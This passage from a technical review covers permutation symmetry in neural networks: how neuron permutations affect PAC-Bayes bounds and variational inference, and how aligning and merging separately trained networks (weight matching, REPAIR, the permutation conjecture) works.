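Let uᵢ be the vector of hidden neuron i's trained incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and let u⁰ᵢ be the same vector at initialisation. The prior is a Gaussian around w₀ with variance λ, so its log density at w is −‖w − w₀‖²/(2λ) plus a constant. Swapping neurons i and j changes the density as follows.

1. After the swap, uⱼ sits in the position where the prior expects u⁰ᵢ, and uᵢ sits where it expects u⁰ⱼ. All other neurons stay in place and cancel.
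2. The log density before the swap, minus the log density after it, is

   [ ‖uⱼ − u⁰ᵢ‖² + ‖uᵢ − u⁰ⱼ‖² − ‖uᵢ − u⁰ᵢ‖² − ‖uⱼ − u⁰ⱼ‖² ] / (2λ)

3. When we expand the squares, the squared lengths cancel and only the cross terms remain:

   log-odds against the swap = ⟨uᵢ − uⱼ, u⁰ᵢ − u⁰ⱼ⟩ / λ

The log-odds are large if two neurons still differ roughly as they did at the start. They would be near zero if training had erased the initial differences, and negative if it had reversed them.

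For T-600, each neuron has 784 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all drawn initially from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. This distribution has a variance of 0.00124. The biases all start at 0.1, so they add nothing to the distance between two initial neurons. The expected squared distance is therefore 2 × 785 × 0.00124 = 1.94. If training barely moves the weights, the log-odds at the starting value λ = e⁻⁶ are 1.94/0.00248, or about 784 nats. Under the prior, the odds of the original order against a single swap are then about 10³⁴⁰ to one.

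Training moves the weights, but the published KL divergence limits how far. Since ‖w − w₀‖²/(2λ) is part of the 5,144 nats, the squared distance from the initialisation is at most 25.5 at this λ, spread over 600 neurons. The root-mean-square change in the difference between two neurons is at most 0.29, compared with an initial distance of 1.39. If a pair changed by this much in the worst possible direction, the log-odds would still be about 620 nats. The optimisation also tunes λ, and a larger λ weakens the preference. At ten times the starting value, the log-odds in the same worst case are 26 nats.

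These odds remove the saving. Each permuted cloud has a higher KL divergence from the prior than Q has, by about 392 nats per displaced neuron, while mixing over more permutations recovers at most ln 600 = 6.4 nats per displaced neuron. Giving all 600! orders equal weight would raise the average KL divergence by about 235,000 nats and recover 3,242 of them. The best mixture puts almost all its weight on the original order, so it is almost identical to Q and gives the same bound of 16.1%.

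### Why the published bound already has the benefit

We can also see this by making the prior invariant without moving its centre to zero. Let P̄ be the equal mixture of the prior around w₀ and all its permuted copies. P̄ is a valid prior because it doesn't depend on the training images. Near the trained weights, only one of its 600! components has appreciable density, so P̄'s density there is the original prior's density divided by 600!.

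The KL divergence from Q to P̄ is therefore 5,144 + 3,242 = 8,386 nats. Because P̄ is symmetric across the copies, we may symmetrise the posterior and subtract 3,242 nats, which gives 5,144 again. For T-1200, the divergence rises from 5,977 to 13,290 nats, and symmetrising the posterior returns it to 5,977. The result is consistent with the original bound but does not improve it, because centring the prior at the initialisation had already avoided the extra nats needed to specify the order of the neurons.

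In the results section of their 2017 paper, Dziugaite and Roy note that larger networks have many more symmetries, and suggest that the true bounds for their networks "might be substantially smaller". They explain in their appendix on symmetries that symmetrising the posterior lowers the KL divergence, provided that the prior is invariant under the symmetries. However, the prior they used is not invariant under permutations.

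So the suggestion may be right about other symmetries, but hidden-neuron permutations can contribute practically nothing. Rescaling is a better candidate, given how much Rouchouse and colleagues gained by searching over it.

In the appendix, Dziugaite and Roy are pessimistic about correcting for permutations, because a worthwhile reduction in the KL divergence needs exponentially many of them. They found it hard to get useful lower limits on the reduction. The upper limits they got from Jensen's inequality were so large that subtracting them could have made the KL divergence negative, as in the table above. They instead used the prior to break the symmetry, and report that this gave much better bounds than a prior centred at zero.

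### What a prior centred at zero costs

Switching to a zero-centred prior would let a user claim the 3,242 nats, but for a network like T-600 it would add far more than that to the KL divergence. Suppose Q stays centred near the initial weights, whose squared length is about 583, and has a variance of 0.00248 for nearly every weight. The best variance for a zero-centred prior is then 0.0037, which gives a KL divergence of about 95,000 nats.

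Moving the centre of Q towards zero would reduce this figure, because most individual weights hardly matter. But neurons whose weights all return to the prior become indistinguishable from one another, so permuting them does not lower the bound. Pitas's experiments are consistent with this, since his MNIST bounds were vacuous with the prior at the origin and non-vacuous with the prior at the initialisation.

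A user who doesn't know which prior will give the smaller bound can fix both in advance and give each bound half of the failure probability δ. This adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the numerator. The user then reports the smaller of the two bounds, one with the prior at the initialisation and no correction, and one with the prior at zero and a proven saving.

### Estimating the saving by sampling permutations

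If the prior is invariant, all that remains is to show how large the saving I(g; w) is. Computing it exactly requires the density of a mixture with h! components, where h is the number of hidden neurons.

Gelberg and colleagues approximate this mixture with a small random sample of it. They draw w from Q and K − 1 permutations g₁, …, g_{K−1} uniformly at random, and average

ln { K Q(w) / [ Q(w) + Q(g₁⁻¹w) + … + Q(g_{K−1}⁻¹w) ] }

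over many draws. They prove that the expected value never exceeds the true saving and approaches it as K grows. The cost is proportional to K, because they use the group structure of the permutations to simplify a standard estimator with a cost proportional to K².

The estimator is little use for correcting a bound, because the sum in the denominator is at least Q(w) and the estimate can therefore never exceed ln K. With K = 20, the largest value used to train MNIST classifiers, the maximum is 3.0 nats. That would lower the T-600 bound by about 0.005 percentage points, even if the prior were invariant. K would have to be 100! to credit the full 363.7 nats for a layer of 100 neurons.

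Uniform sampling also misses the permutations that matter most, those that swap two similar neurons and so produce the copies most likely to overlap with Q. A random permutation moves nearly every neuron in a wide layer. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby copies more often, partly because the variance of their estimator grows with the size of the network. They designed the estimator for training, where its low upper limit matters less. Once the copies are well separated, the true saving and the estimate are both constant, so neither affects the gradient.

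### A certificate from the distances between neurons

For a network with one hidden layer, the distances between the neurons give a guaranteed lower limit on the saving, without sampling. The derivation below is new, but it only combines two published inequalities.

Suppose every weight has the same standard deviation s under Q, and let μ be the centre of Q. Each permuted cloud is then a Gaussian of the same width, centred at a permuted version of μ. In this part, uᵢ is the vector of weights attached to neuron i at μ.

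1. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound the entropy of a mixture from below using the distances between its components. One version uses the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫ √(pq), which for two Gaussians of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by 8s².
2. The saving is the entropy of the mixture minus the entropy of one component. All permuted clouds play the same role, so the average over components in the bound reduces to a single term:

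   I ≥ ln h! − ln Σ_τ exp( −‖μ − τμ‖² / 8s² )

   where the sum runs over all h! permutations τ.
3. The squared distance ‖μ − τμ‖² is the sum over neurons of ‖uᵢ − u_τ(i)‖². Each term in the sum over τ is therefore a product of entries of the matrix

   Aᵢⱼ = exp( −‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / 8s² )

   with one entry from each row and each column. The sum of these products is called the permanent of A, and computing it exactly is impractical for a wide layer.
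4. The permanent of a matrix with no negative entries is at most the product of its row sums, a bound that Lavi (2018), in *The permanent and diagonal products on the set of nonnegative matrices*, also states for column sums. Multiplying out the row sums gives every way of choosing one entry per row, including all the choices in the permanent, and the extra terms can't be negative.

Putting these together gives

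I ≥ ln h! − Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( −‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / 8s² )

The inner sum includes j = i, which contributes 1. If all the neurons are far apart compared with s, every inner sum is close to 1 and the certificate is close to ln(h!). If some neurons are close together, their inner sums are larger and the certificate is smaller. If the certificate is negative, it is replaced by zero, since mutual information cannot be negative.

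The two-neuron example shows how much each inequality loses. Its neurons have weights 1 and −1, and the exact savings are those calculated earlier.

| Width s of each cloud | Exact saving (nats) | Limit after step 2 | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.439 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0 |

The row-sum bound is the weaker of the two, but the difference hardly matters at the widths that gave useful error bounds. The table below shows the certificate for 100 neurons that are all equally far apart. Its last column is calculated from a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, a training error of 3%, 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, which give a bound of 7.7% before any correction.

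| Distance between neurons | Certified saving (nats) | Corrected bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4s | 97.0 | 7.4% |
| 5s | 196.0 | 7.1% |
| 6s | 289.6 | 6.8% |
| 8s | 360.5 | 6.6% |

At a distance of 8s, the certificate is already within 1% of the maximum of 363.7 nats. In general, it is within 1 nat of ln h! if all pairs are at least 4s√(ln h) apart. This distance is 8.6s for 100 neurons and 10.1s for 600. The initial neurons of T-600 are about 28 standard deviations apart if s = √λ = 0.05. With an invariant prior, a posterior with such distances would get nearly all of the 3,242 nats. So the copies of T-600 do not overlap, and the subtraction fails only because of the prior.

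The argument also works for the usual diagonal Gaussian, with a separate variance for every weight. Aᵢⱼ is then a product over the weights k of neurons i and j, with factors

√( 2√(vᵢₖvⱼₖ) / (vᵢₖ + vⱼₖ) ) · exp( −(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ)² / [4(vᵢₖ + vⱼₖ)] )

where vᵢₖ is the variance of weight k of neuron i. Equal variances give the formula above.

Deeper networks need more care because permuting two adjacent hidden layers rearranges both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix between them. A user can certify one hidden layer at a time and take the largest result. Certificates for non-adjacent hidden layers, such as the first and third, can be added because they involve different weights, which a diagonal Gaussian treats as independent.

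To use the certificate in a bound:

1. Fix an invariant prior before looking at the data, and compute the KL divergence and the training error of Q as usual.
2. Compute Aᵢⱼ for every pair of hidden neurons. For 600 neurons there are about 180,000 pairs.
3. Take the logarithms of the row sums and subtract their total from ln h!.
4. Subtract the result from the KL divergence, or zero if it is negative, and invert the small kl.

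The training error stays the same. The certificate is a fixed number for a given Q, so it needs no extra failure probability.

### Variational training that ignores the copies

So far the correction has come after training. If the training objective uses the uncorrected KL divergence, the symmetry can also affect which Q the optimiser finds. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from variational inference with diagonal Gaussians, known as mean-field variational inference.

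Kurle and colleagues solve this exactly for the linear model described earlier, in which the output is the average of K weights. At K = 100, the diagonal Gaussian that predicts as well as the exact posterior has a KL divergence of 208.1 nats. Maximising the ordinary ELBO can't produce this Gaussian. An optimal Q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its KL divergence can't exceed the largest possible improvement in fit over the prior. For their ten observations, that limit is 170.8 nats, and the required divergence exceeds it when K is above 82.

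The optimiser therefore widens Q until it resembles the prior. Their formula for the optimal variances gives the predicted output a standard deviation of 0.61 at K = 100, compared with 0.08 for the exact posterior and 1 for the prior. At K = 1,000 it is 0.92. Only the number of redundant weights has changed, not the data. When the objective accounts for the symmetry, the optimum is the exact posterior for every K.

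(The paper's formula for the optimal means would pull the predicted output towards the prior too. Maximising the ELBO directly gives a mean output of 0.994 for every K, which agrees with the exact posterior, so only the variance collapses.)

The linear model has a continuous symmetry, whereas the penalty from permutations has an upper limit and changes only while the clouds overlap. The example therefore does not show that permutations alone make a neural network's posterior collapse. Kurle and colleagues had not found an efficient way to compute the correction for networks with several layers.

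### Averaging between copies

For permutations, the better-documented effect is that a single Gaussian can settle between two copies rather than on one. Gelberg and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to a target made of two equal Gaussian peaks, starting it exactly on one peak and minimising its KL divergence from the target. When the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fit moved to the midpoint. At larger distances it stayed on one peak. The threshold distance grew in proportion to the width of the peaks.

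Swapping two neurons moves the weight vector √2 times the distance between them. If the same threshold holds in a network, pairs less than about 3.5 standard deviations apart are therefore at risk, but pairs as far apart as those in T-600 are not.

In the two-neuron network, where the fitted Gaussian did settle between the solutions, Gelberg and colleagues also trained a symmetrised posterior with K = 2. The mean squared test error fell from 0.18 to 0.12 at a = 0.2 and from 0.11 to 0.09 at a = 0.05. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations across ten runs, which were between 0.15 and 0.22. The fit to the Bayesian posterior improved more clearly, with the normalised symmetrised ELBO rising from −0.031 to −0.019 at a = 0.2.

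The test also makes the midpoint look better than it is, because it averages the predictions of 1,000 draws. A Gaussian centred at (0, 0) with standard deviation s has an average output of 0.80s|x|, which equals the target a|x| when s = 1.25a. Individual draws are much worse, since half of them give both neurons the same sign, and the network then outputs zero for either all positive inputs or all negative inputs. A PAC-Bayes bound on the error of individual draws would include those failures.

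On MNIST, with all ten digits and one hidden layer, the gains were small.

| Hidden neurons | Ordinary training | Symmetrised, K = 20 | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 88.379% | 88.408% | 0.029 |
| 10 | 93.217% | 93.221% | 0.004 |
| 20 | 94.836% | 94.905% | 0.069 |
| 30 | 95.432% | 95.552% | 0.120 |

The standard deviation across ten runs was about 0.025 points, so the gain at 30 neurons is real but has little practical value. Five permutations produced most of it, 0.102 points.

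Gelberg and colleagues attribute the larger gain in wider networks to copies moving closer together, and cite their theorem on the distance to the nearest copy. The theorem is too loose to explain these results. With 784 inputs, 30 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, its upper limit on that distance is about 590 times the length of the weight vector, but no copy can be more than twice that length away. With the same inputs and outputs, the limit only becomes informative at around e⁷⁹⁵ hidden neurons. Copies may still be close in these networks, for instance because many weights stay near the prior, but that would have to be measured.

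### Removing the copies before training

The alternative is to change the network so that it has no equivalent copies to average between. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2024) fixes some weights in a pattern that gives each hidden neuron a different set of fixed connections. Swapping two neurons then changes the function, unless the weights involved happen to fit the other neuron's pattern. A "light" version fixes one connection for most neurons, and a "heavy" version fixes many more, which makes accidental matches less likely.

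Rochussen tested this on a small regression task about the energy efficiency of buildings, using two hidden layers of 50 neurons and mean-field variational inference. The table gives the root-mean-square test error.

| Fixed weights | Light version | Heavy version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set to zero | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| Set to c or −c | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Set to values from an ordinary trained network | 0.091 | 0.090 |
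| Same number, chosen at random, set to c or −c | 0.093 | 0.096 |

Ordinary training had an error of 0.115. Most versions improved on this, but the light version with zeros was slightly worse. Rochussen nevertheless writes that all six structured schemes helped. The random choices, meant as a control without symmetry breaking, achieved about half of the best improvement. They are an imperfect control because random fixed weights also tend to give each neuron a different pattern. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of removing copies from the benefit of having fewer uncertain weights.

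The same idea works in a PAC-Bayes bound if the pattern and the fixed values are chosen without the training data. The fixed weights then have the same values under P and Q and add nothing to the KL divergence. Values from a trained network do not qualify unless that network was trained on separate data. The c that Rochussen used in this experiment does not qualify either, because it was optimised along with the posterior. A prior centred at the random initialisation breaks the symmetry in a similar way, but without fixing any weights.

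## Aligning two trained networks and measuring the barrier between them

Two networks trained separately on the same data end up with different weights. Some of this difference may be only in the order of the neurons, since each run can approach any of the equivalent copies of a solution. One can test this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's and checking whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the two weight vectors.

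### The procedure and the formula

For two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, the points on the line are θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1. The usual definition of the loss barrier, which Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, credit to a 2021 paper by Entezari and colleagues, is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂) ]

Two solutions have linear mode connectivity if B is close to zero. The test has four steps.

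1. Train two networks with the same architecture from different initial weights.
2. Compute the loss and the error rate at 25 to 30 evenly spaced values of α, and take the largest excess over the interpolated level.
3. Find the permutation that best matches the second network's neurons to the first's, and apply it. Check that the outputs have not changed.
4. Repeat step 2 with the permuted network.

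Published barriers are not always comparable, because papers define them differently. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) subtract the average of the two end values from the maximum along the path. If the loss rises linearly from 0.10 to 0.14, their definition gives a barrier of 0.02, while the formula above gives zero. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) measures the barrier only at the midpoint, α = ½. A midpoint barrier can be negative, because the averaged network sometimes performs better than both endpoint networks.

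### One swap in the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network from earlier, the point halfway between (a, −a) and its copy (−a, a) outputs zero for every input. A fraction α of the way from the first to the second, the output is |1 − 2α| · a|x| and the loss is (100/3)a²(1 − |1 − 2α|)². With a = 1, the loss rises from zero at either end to 8.3 a quarter of the way along and 33.3 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 33.3. Swapping the neurons of the second network gives it the same weights as the first, which removes the barrier.

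Separately trained networks are rarely exact copies. Suppose that one run stops at (1.05, −0.98) and another at (−1.03, 0.96).

| | Second network as trained | After one swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its weights | (−1.03, 0.96) | (0.96, −1.03) |
| Average loss of the two ends | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Loss at the midpoint | 32.7 | 0.0008 |
| Barrier | 33.3 | 0 |

After the swap, both networks lie in the same round bowl. Their average has a lower loss than either, because their errors partly cancel.

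### Runs that share their early training

Before anyone tried to align networks on a large scale, Frankle and colleagues asked how long two runs must share their training to end up connected. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and random image augmentations. They measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the two networks' final weights. They called a network stable if the error barrier, averaged over three initialisations with three pairs of runs each, was below 2 percentage points.

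| Network | Data | Point from which it is stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | MNIST | Initialisation |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

In the four larger networks, the barrier between copies that shared only their initial weights was so high that the error rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later in training had lower barriers, but they also had less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the trend, Frankle and colleagues trained some copies for the full number of steps regardless of when they were made, and the barriers were the same.

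These figures are for test error. On the training images, which a PAC-Bayes bound uses, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable within the range tested.

The LeNet result agrees with the earlier calculation for T-600, another small MNIST network, where the random initialisation almost fixed the order of the neurons. In larger networks, sharing the initial weights is not enough.

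### The permutation conjecture

Training runs that start from different initial weights have no common neuron order, even at the start. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, in sufficiently wide networks, these differences in order explain the barriers between trained solutions. They proposed that nearly all solutions found by SGD belong to a set in which one permutation can be chosen for each solution so that any two permuted solutions have almost no barrier between them. Apart from permuted copies, the low-loss region would then be roughly convex.

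The original evidence for the conjecture was limited. The main test compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of one network, and found no difference. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the test would give the same result if the networks had settled in many unrelated basins, all with high barriers between them. The original search for good permutations took days and lowered the barriers only modestly, except in networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. A proper test required a better way to find the permutation.

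### Matching neurons by their weights

Weight matching searches for the permutation that brings the second network as close as possible to the first in weight space. Reordering a weight vector does not change its length, so minimising the squared distance is equivalent to maximising the inner product. With one hidden layer, that inner product is a sum over matched pairs of neurons. Finding the best pairing is therefore a linear assignment problem, which involves choosing one entry from each row and column of a table to maximise their sum.

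Networks A and B each have two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Each bracket lists a neuron's two incoming weights, then its outgoing weight. The entries are the inner products of these weight vectors.

| | B1 (3, 1, 1) | B2 (−1, −1, 2) | B3 (1, 2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (2, 1, 1) | 8 | −1 | **5** |
| A2 (2, −1, 1) | **6** | 1 | 1 |
| A3 (−1, 0, 2) | −1 | **5** | 1 |

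Picking the largest entry first pairs A1 with B1, and the best remaining choices bring the total to 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. The best assignment, in bold, omits the 8 but totals 5 + 6 + 5 = 16. The squared distance between the networks is 40 minus twice the total, so it falls from 20 in the original order to 12 with the greedy choice and 8 with the best one. With three neurons, all six assignments can be checked by hand, but for wide layers the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in polynomial time.

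The best match depends on how the neurons are scaled. Multiplying B1's incoming weights by three and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves B's function unchanged, but the first column becomes 21.3, 15.3 and −3·3 + 2/3 = −8.3. The best match now pairs A1 with B1, for a total of 27.3, while the original best match totals 25.3. Converting both ReLU networks to the standard scaling before matching removes this dependence.

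Deeper networks are harder, because each weight matrix between two hidden layers has permuted rows and permuted columns. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers. Their algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time. With the other permutations fixed, the table of scores for layer ℓ is

Wₗᴬ Pₗ₋₁ (Wₗᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₗ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁ᴮ

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both with the neighbouring layers in their current order. The algorithm solves this assignment problem for one layer at a time, taking the layers in random order, and stops when no layer changes. It must stop eventually, because every change raises the total and there are finitely many permutations, but it may not find the best permutations.

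On a V100 graphics processor, the algorithm took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for a ResNet-50. When Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network at random, the algorithm recovered the exact shuffle in three or four passes. For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, stopping after one pass gave a merged network about 7% accuracy, compared with 51% when the algorithm ran to the end.

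### Matching neurons by their activations

Activation matching feeds the same inputs to both networks and pairs neurons that respond similarly. It scores each possible pair by the inner product of their activations or, as in the method Jordan and colleagues use, by their correlation. The scores for each layer do not depend on those for other layers, so one assignment problem per layer is enough.

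If the inputs in the three-neuron example come from a standard Gaussian, the correlation between two neurons' preactivations (their values before the ReLU) is the cosine of the angle between their incoming weights. The pairing in bold then has a total correlation of 2.21, compared with 1.70 for the greedy pairing. Rescaling a neuron does not change these angles, so matching by correlation gives the same pairing at every scale.

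Ainsworth and colleagues found that the two methods perform similarly, although weight matching uses no data and is orders of magnitude faster. They also tried learning the permutation by gradient descent on the loss at the midpoint, which gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

### Why averaged networks lose variance

Even well-matched neurons are not identical. Let X₁ and X₂ be the preactivations of a matched pair in the first layer, with equal variance and correlation ρ. The averaged network computes (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose variance is

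Var(X) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X₁)

Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. They could not extend the calculation rigorously to deeper layers, but if each layer lost 30% of the remaining variance, only 3% would be left after ten layers. In their measurements, the variance had fallen by more than a factor of ten in the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks, so those layers barely reacted to the input and the networks could not tell images apart.

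Their method, REPAIR, resets the statistics:

1. Measure each channel's mean and standard deviation in the two original networks.
2. Interpolate both values at the chosen α to get the targets.
3. Run about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network, and rescale and shift each channel to meet its targets.
4. Absorb the rescaling and the shift into the weights and biases.

At the midpoint between the two networks, a first-layer channel that retains 70% of its variance must have its activations multiplied by 1/√0.7 ≈ 1.2 to restore that variance. The table shows the accuracy of the averaged network after alignment.

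| Network and data | Before the reset | After the reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times normal width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| The same with layer normalisation | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18s were 95.5% accurate, so little of their barrier remains. On ImageNet, the remaining error barrier is 20.1 percentage points at normal width and 12.9 at double width.

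Layer normalisation standardises each layer's values separately for every input, so lost variance does not build up. Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training, and these no longer fit the averaged network. Jordan and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier work by Singh and Jaggi left a 16-point barrier between standard ResNets, while Ainsworth and colleagues, who used layer normalisation on CIFAR-10, found none.

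The reset makes the conjecture harder to test because it changes the weights, so the repaired network no longer lies on the straight line. A low barrier after REPAIR shows that there is a good network near the line, but the line itself may still have high loss.

### What Git Re-Basin achieved, and where it failed

On MNIST, all three of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. On CIFAR-10, the barrier fell as the networks got wider. It remained for ResNet-20s of normal width but reached zero for very wide ones, the first such result for separately trained ResNets. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching the networks and recomputing their batch statistics lowered the barrier by 67%.

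The paper lists further failures:

- networks early in training
- VGG networks on MNIST
- fully connected MNIST networks trained by SGD with a very low learning rate, or by the Adam optimiser with a very high one
- ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries

A failed search does not refute the conjecture, because the algorithm may have missed a good permutation. For tiny networks it is possible to try every permutation, and Ainsworth and colleagues built a pair that none of them connects. The inputs fill the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and the positive class is the quarter where x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Both networks have two hidden layers of two neurons. One checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse.

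On this square, both networks compute exactly −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) and make no errors, but for each of the four possible orderings, the network at the midpoint mislabels a quarter of the square. In two cases it assigns every point to the negative class, and in the other two it assigns every point with x₁ < x₂ to the positive class. The example does not contradict the conjecture, because the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find and these weights were set by hand. It also shows that two networks can compute the same function without being permuted or rescaled versions of each other.

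### Width with and without alignment

The clearest theoretical support concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, a 2025 conference paper, studies such networks when they learn from the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. As the number of hidden neurons m grows, the barrier after the best permutation falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. For large m it shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling m halves it, and this rate does not worsen as the input dimension grows. Experiments on synthetic data and MNIST agree with the theory.

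However, width can remove barriers without alignment. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged separately trained, very wide networks without reordering their neurons. The table gives the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, with standard deviations. VGG-11 and the fully connected networks were 16 times their normal width, and ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width.

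| Network and data | No alignment | After weight matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did not hurt accuracy either. The spreads are too large to conclude that alignment does harm, but it is clearly not essential at these network widths.

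A network with four hidden neurons and trainable outgoing weights shows how this can work. Network A fits |x| with its first two neurons, and its other weights are zero. Network B does the same with its last two. At the midpoint, the nonzero weights are halved in both layers, so each pair of neurons contributes |x|/4 and the output is |x|/2, which has the right shape at half the scale. In the original two-neuron network, the midpoint output was zero because each neuron's incoming weights had opposite signs in the two solutions and cancelled.

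Ito and colleagues find approximately the same behaviour in wide networks, where the output of layer ℓ at the midpoint is close to the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer, divided by 2^ℓ. One condition for this is that each network's weights map the other network's activations to nearly zero, which is easier when the weight matrices have low rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers weakened weight decay, which raises the rank.

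Shrinking the final class scores does not change the predicted classes, but it raises the usual training loss because the predicted probabilities become less confident. Ito and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a fitted constant before measuring the loss barrier. A bound on the error rate does not need this correction.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for permutations that keep the two networks' computations apart, instead of pairing similar neurons. With these permutations, calibrated linear connectivity appears in narrower networks than it does without permutation. The method also merges a network trained on MNIST with one trained on Fashion-MNIST, a case where weight matching struggles. A low barrier after a permutation therefore does not prove that the two networks contain the same neurons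 in a different order.

### Fixed neuron identities, experts and attention heads

If some weights are fixed in a different pattern for each neuron, as in Rochussen's partly fixed networks, each neuron might learn the same role in separate training runs, and the trained networks would need no alignment. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They call neurons identifiable if they learn the same roles in separate runs.

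Removing the permutation symmetry from an architecture may not make neurons' roles consistent across training runs. Suppose a neuron has to compute x₁, but its weight on x₁ is fixed at zero. If x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, the neuron can use x₂ instead with a weight of 1, so it can still swap roles with another neuron. If x₂ is always 0.01x₁, it needs a weight of 100. Weight decay penalises such a large weight, so another neuron will usually compute x₁ after training. In Bürgin and colleagues' theory, roles are consistent across runs when every reassignment requires much larger weights, and this depends on the data as well as the architecture.

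A mixture-of-experts model has several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output for a given input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, show that reordering the experts together with their gate weights, or adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights, does not change the output. They prove that, under mild conditions, the gate has no other symmetries. After aligning two models with an algorithm that matches their experts, they found linear connectivity in models that use all experts at once, only a few, or some shared ones.

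Aligning transformers requires more than permutations, because reordering heads or neurons cannot undo the invertible-matrix symmetries of attention described earlier. Bürgin and colleagues cite several alignment methods from 2024 and 2025 for transformers and for these larger families of transformations.

### The evidence for and against the conjecture

Most of the supporting evidence concerns connectivity between pairs of networks, which *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls weak connectivity. The conjecture requires strong connectivity, in which each network gets one permutation that works with all the others. Even if networks B and C are each aligned to network A, there can still be a barrier between B and C. The paper finds that barriers among three networks fall as width increases, which it presents as the first evidence that strong connectivity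 may hold under some conditions.

Merging several networks at once gives similar results. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned and averaged five MNIST networks, which lowered the test loss by 43%. However, the training error rose from zero to 0.48%, and the test accuracy fell to 98.3%, below that of every original network. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that their algorithm aligns each network to the average of the others, and that this average may have a high loss. The paper merges networks in pairs instead. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, aligns all networks to a shared ordering, so the pairwise matches cannot contradict each other.

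*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) cites results from another alignment method, Sinkhorn re-basin, which left a small barrier between two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 but a large one between VGG networks. The paper proposes a weaker conjecture, that the solutions form a star domain. This means that low-loss straight lines connect at least one solution to all the others, but do not necessarily connect every pair of solutions.

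Proofs exist only for simple networks. For certain linear networks (those without an activation function), *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that permuting neurons can allow a zero-loss path between solutions that otherwise have none. In these networks, any two zero-loss solutions with one hidden layer differ by an invertible matrix acting on that layer. The matrix's determinant cannot change continuously from negative to positive without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible. Swapping two neurons flips the determinant's sign, which makes a zero-loss path possible. That path may be curved, so the proof supports only part of the conjecture.

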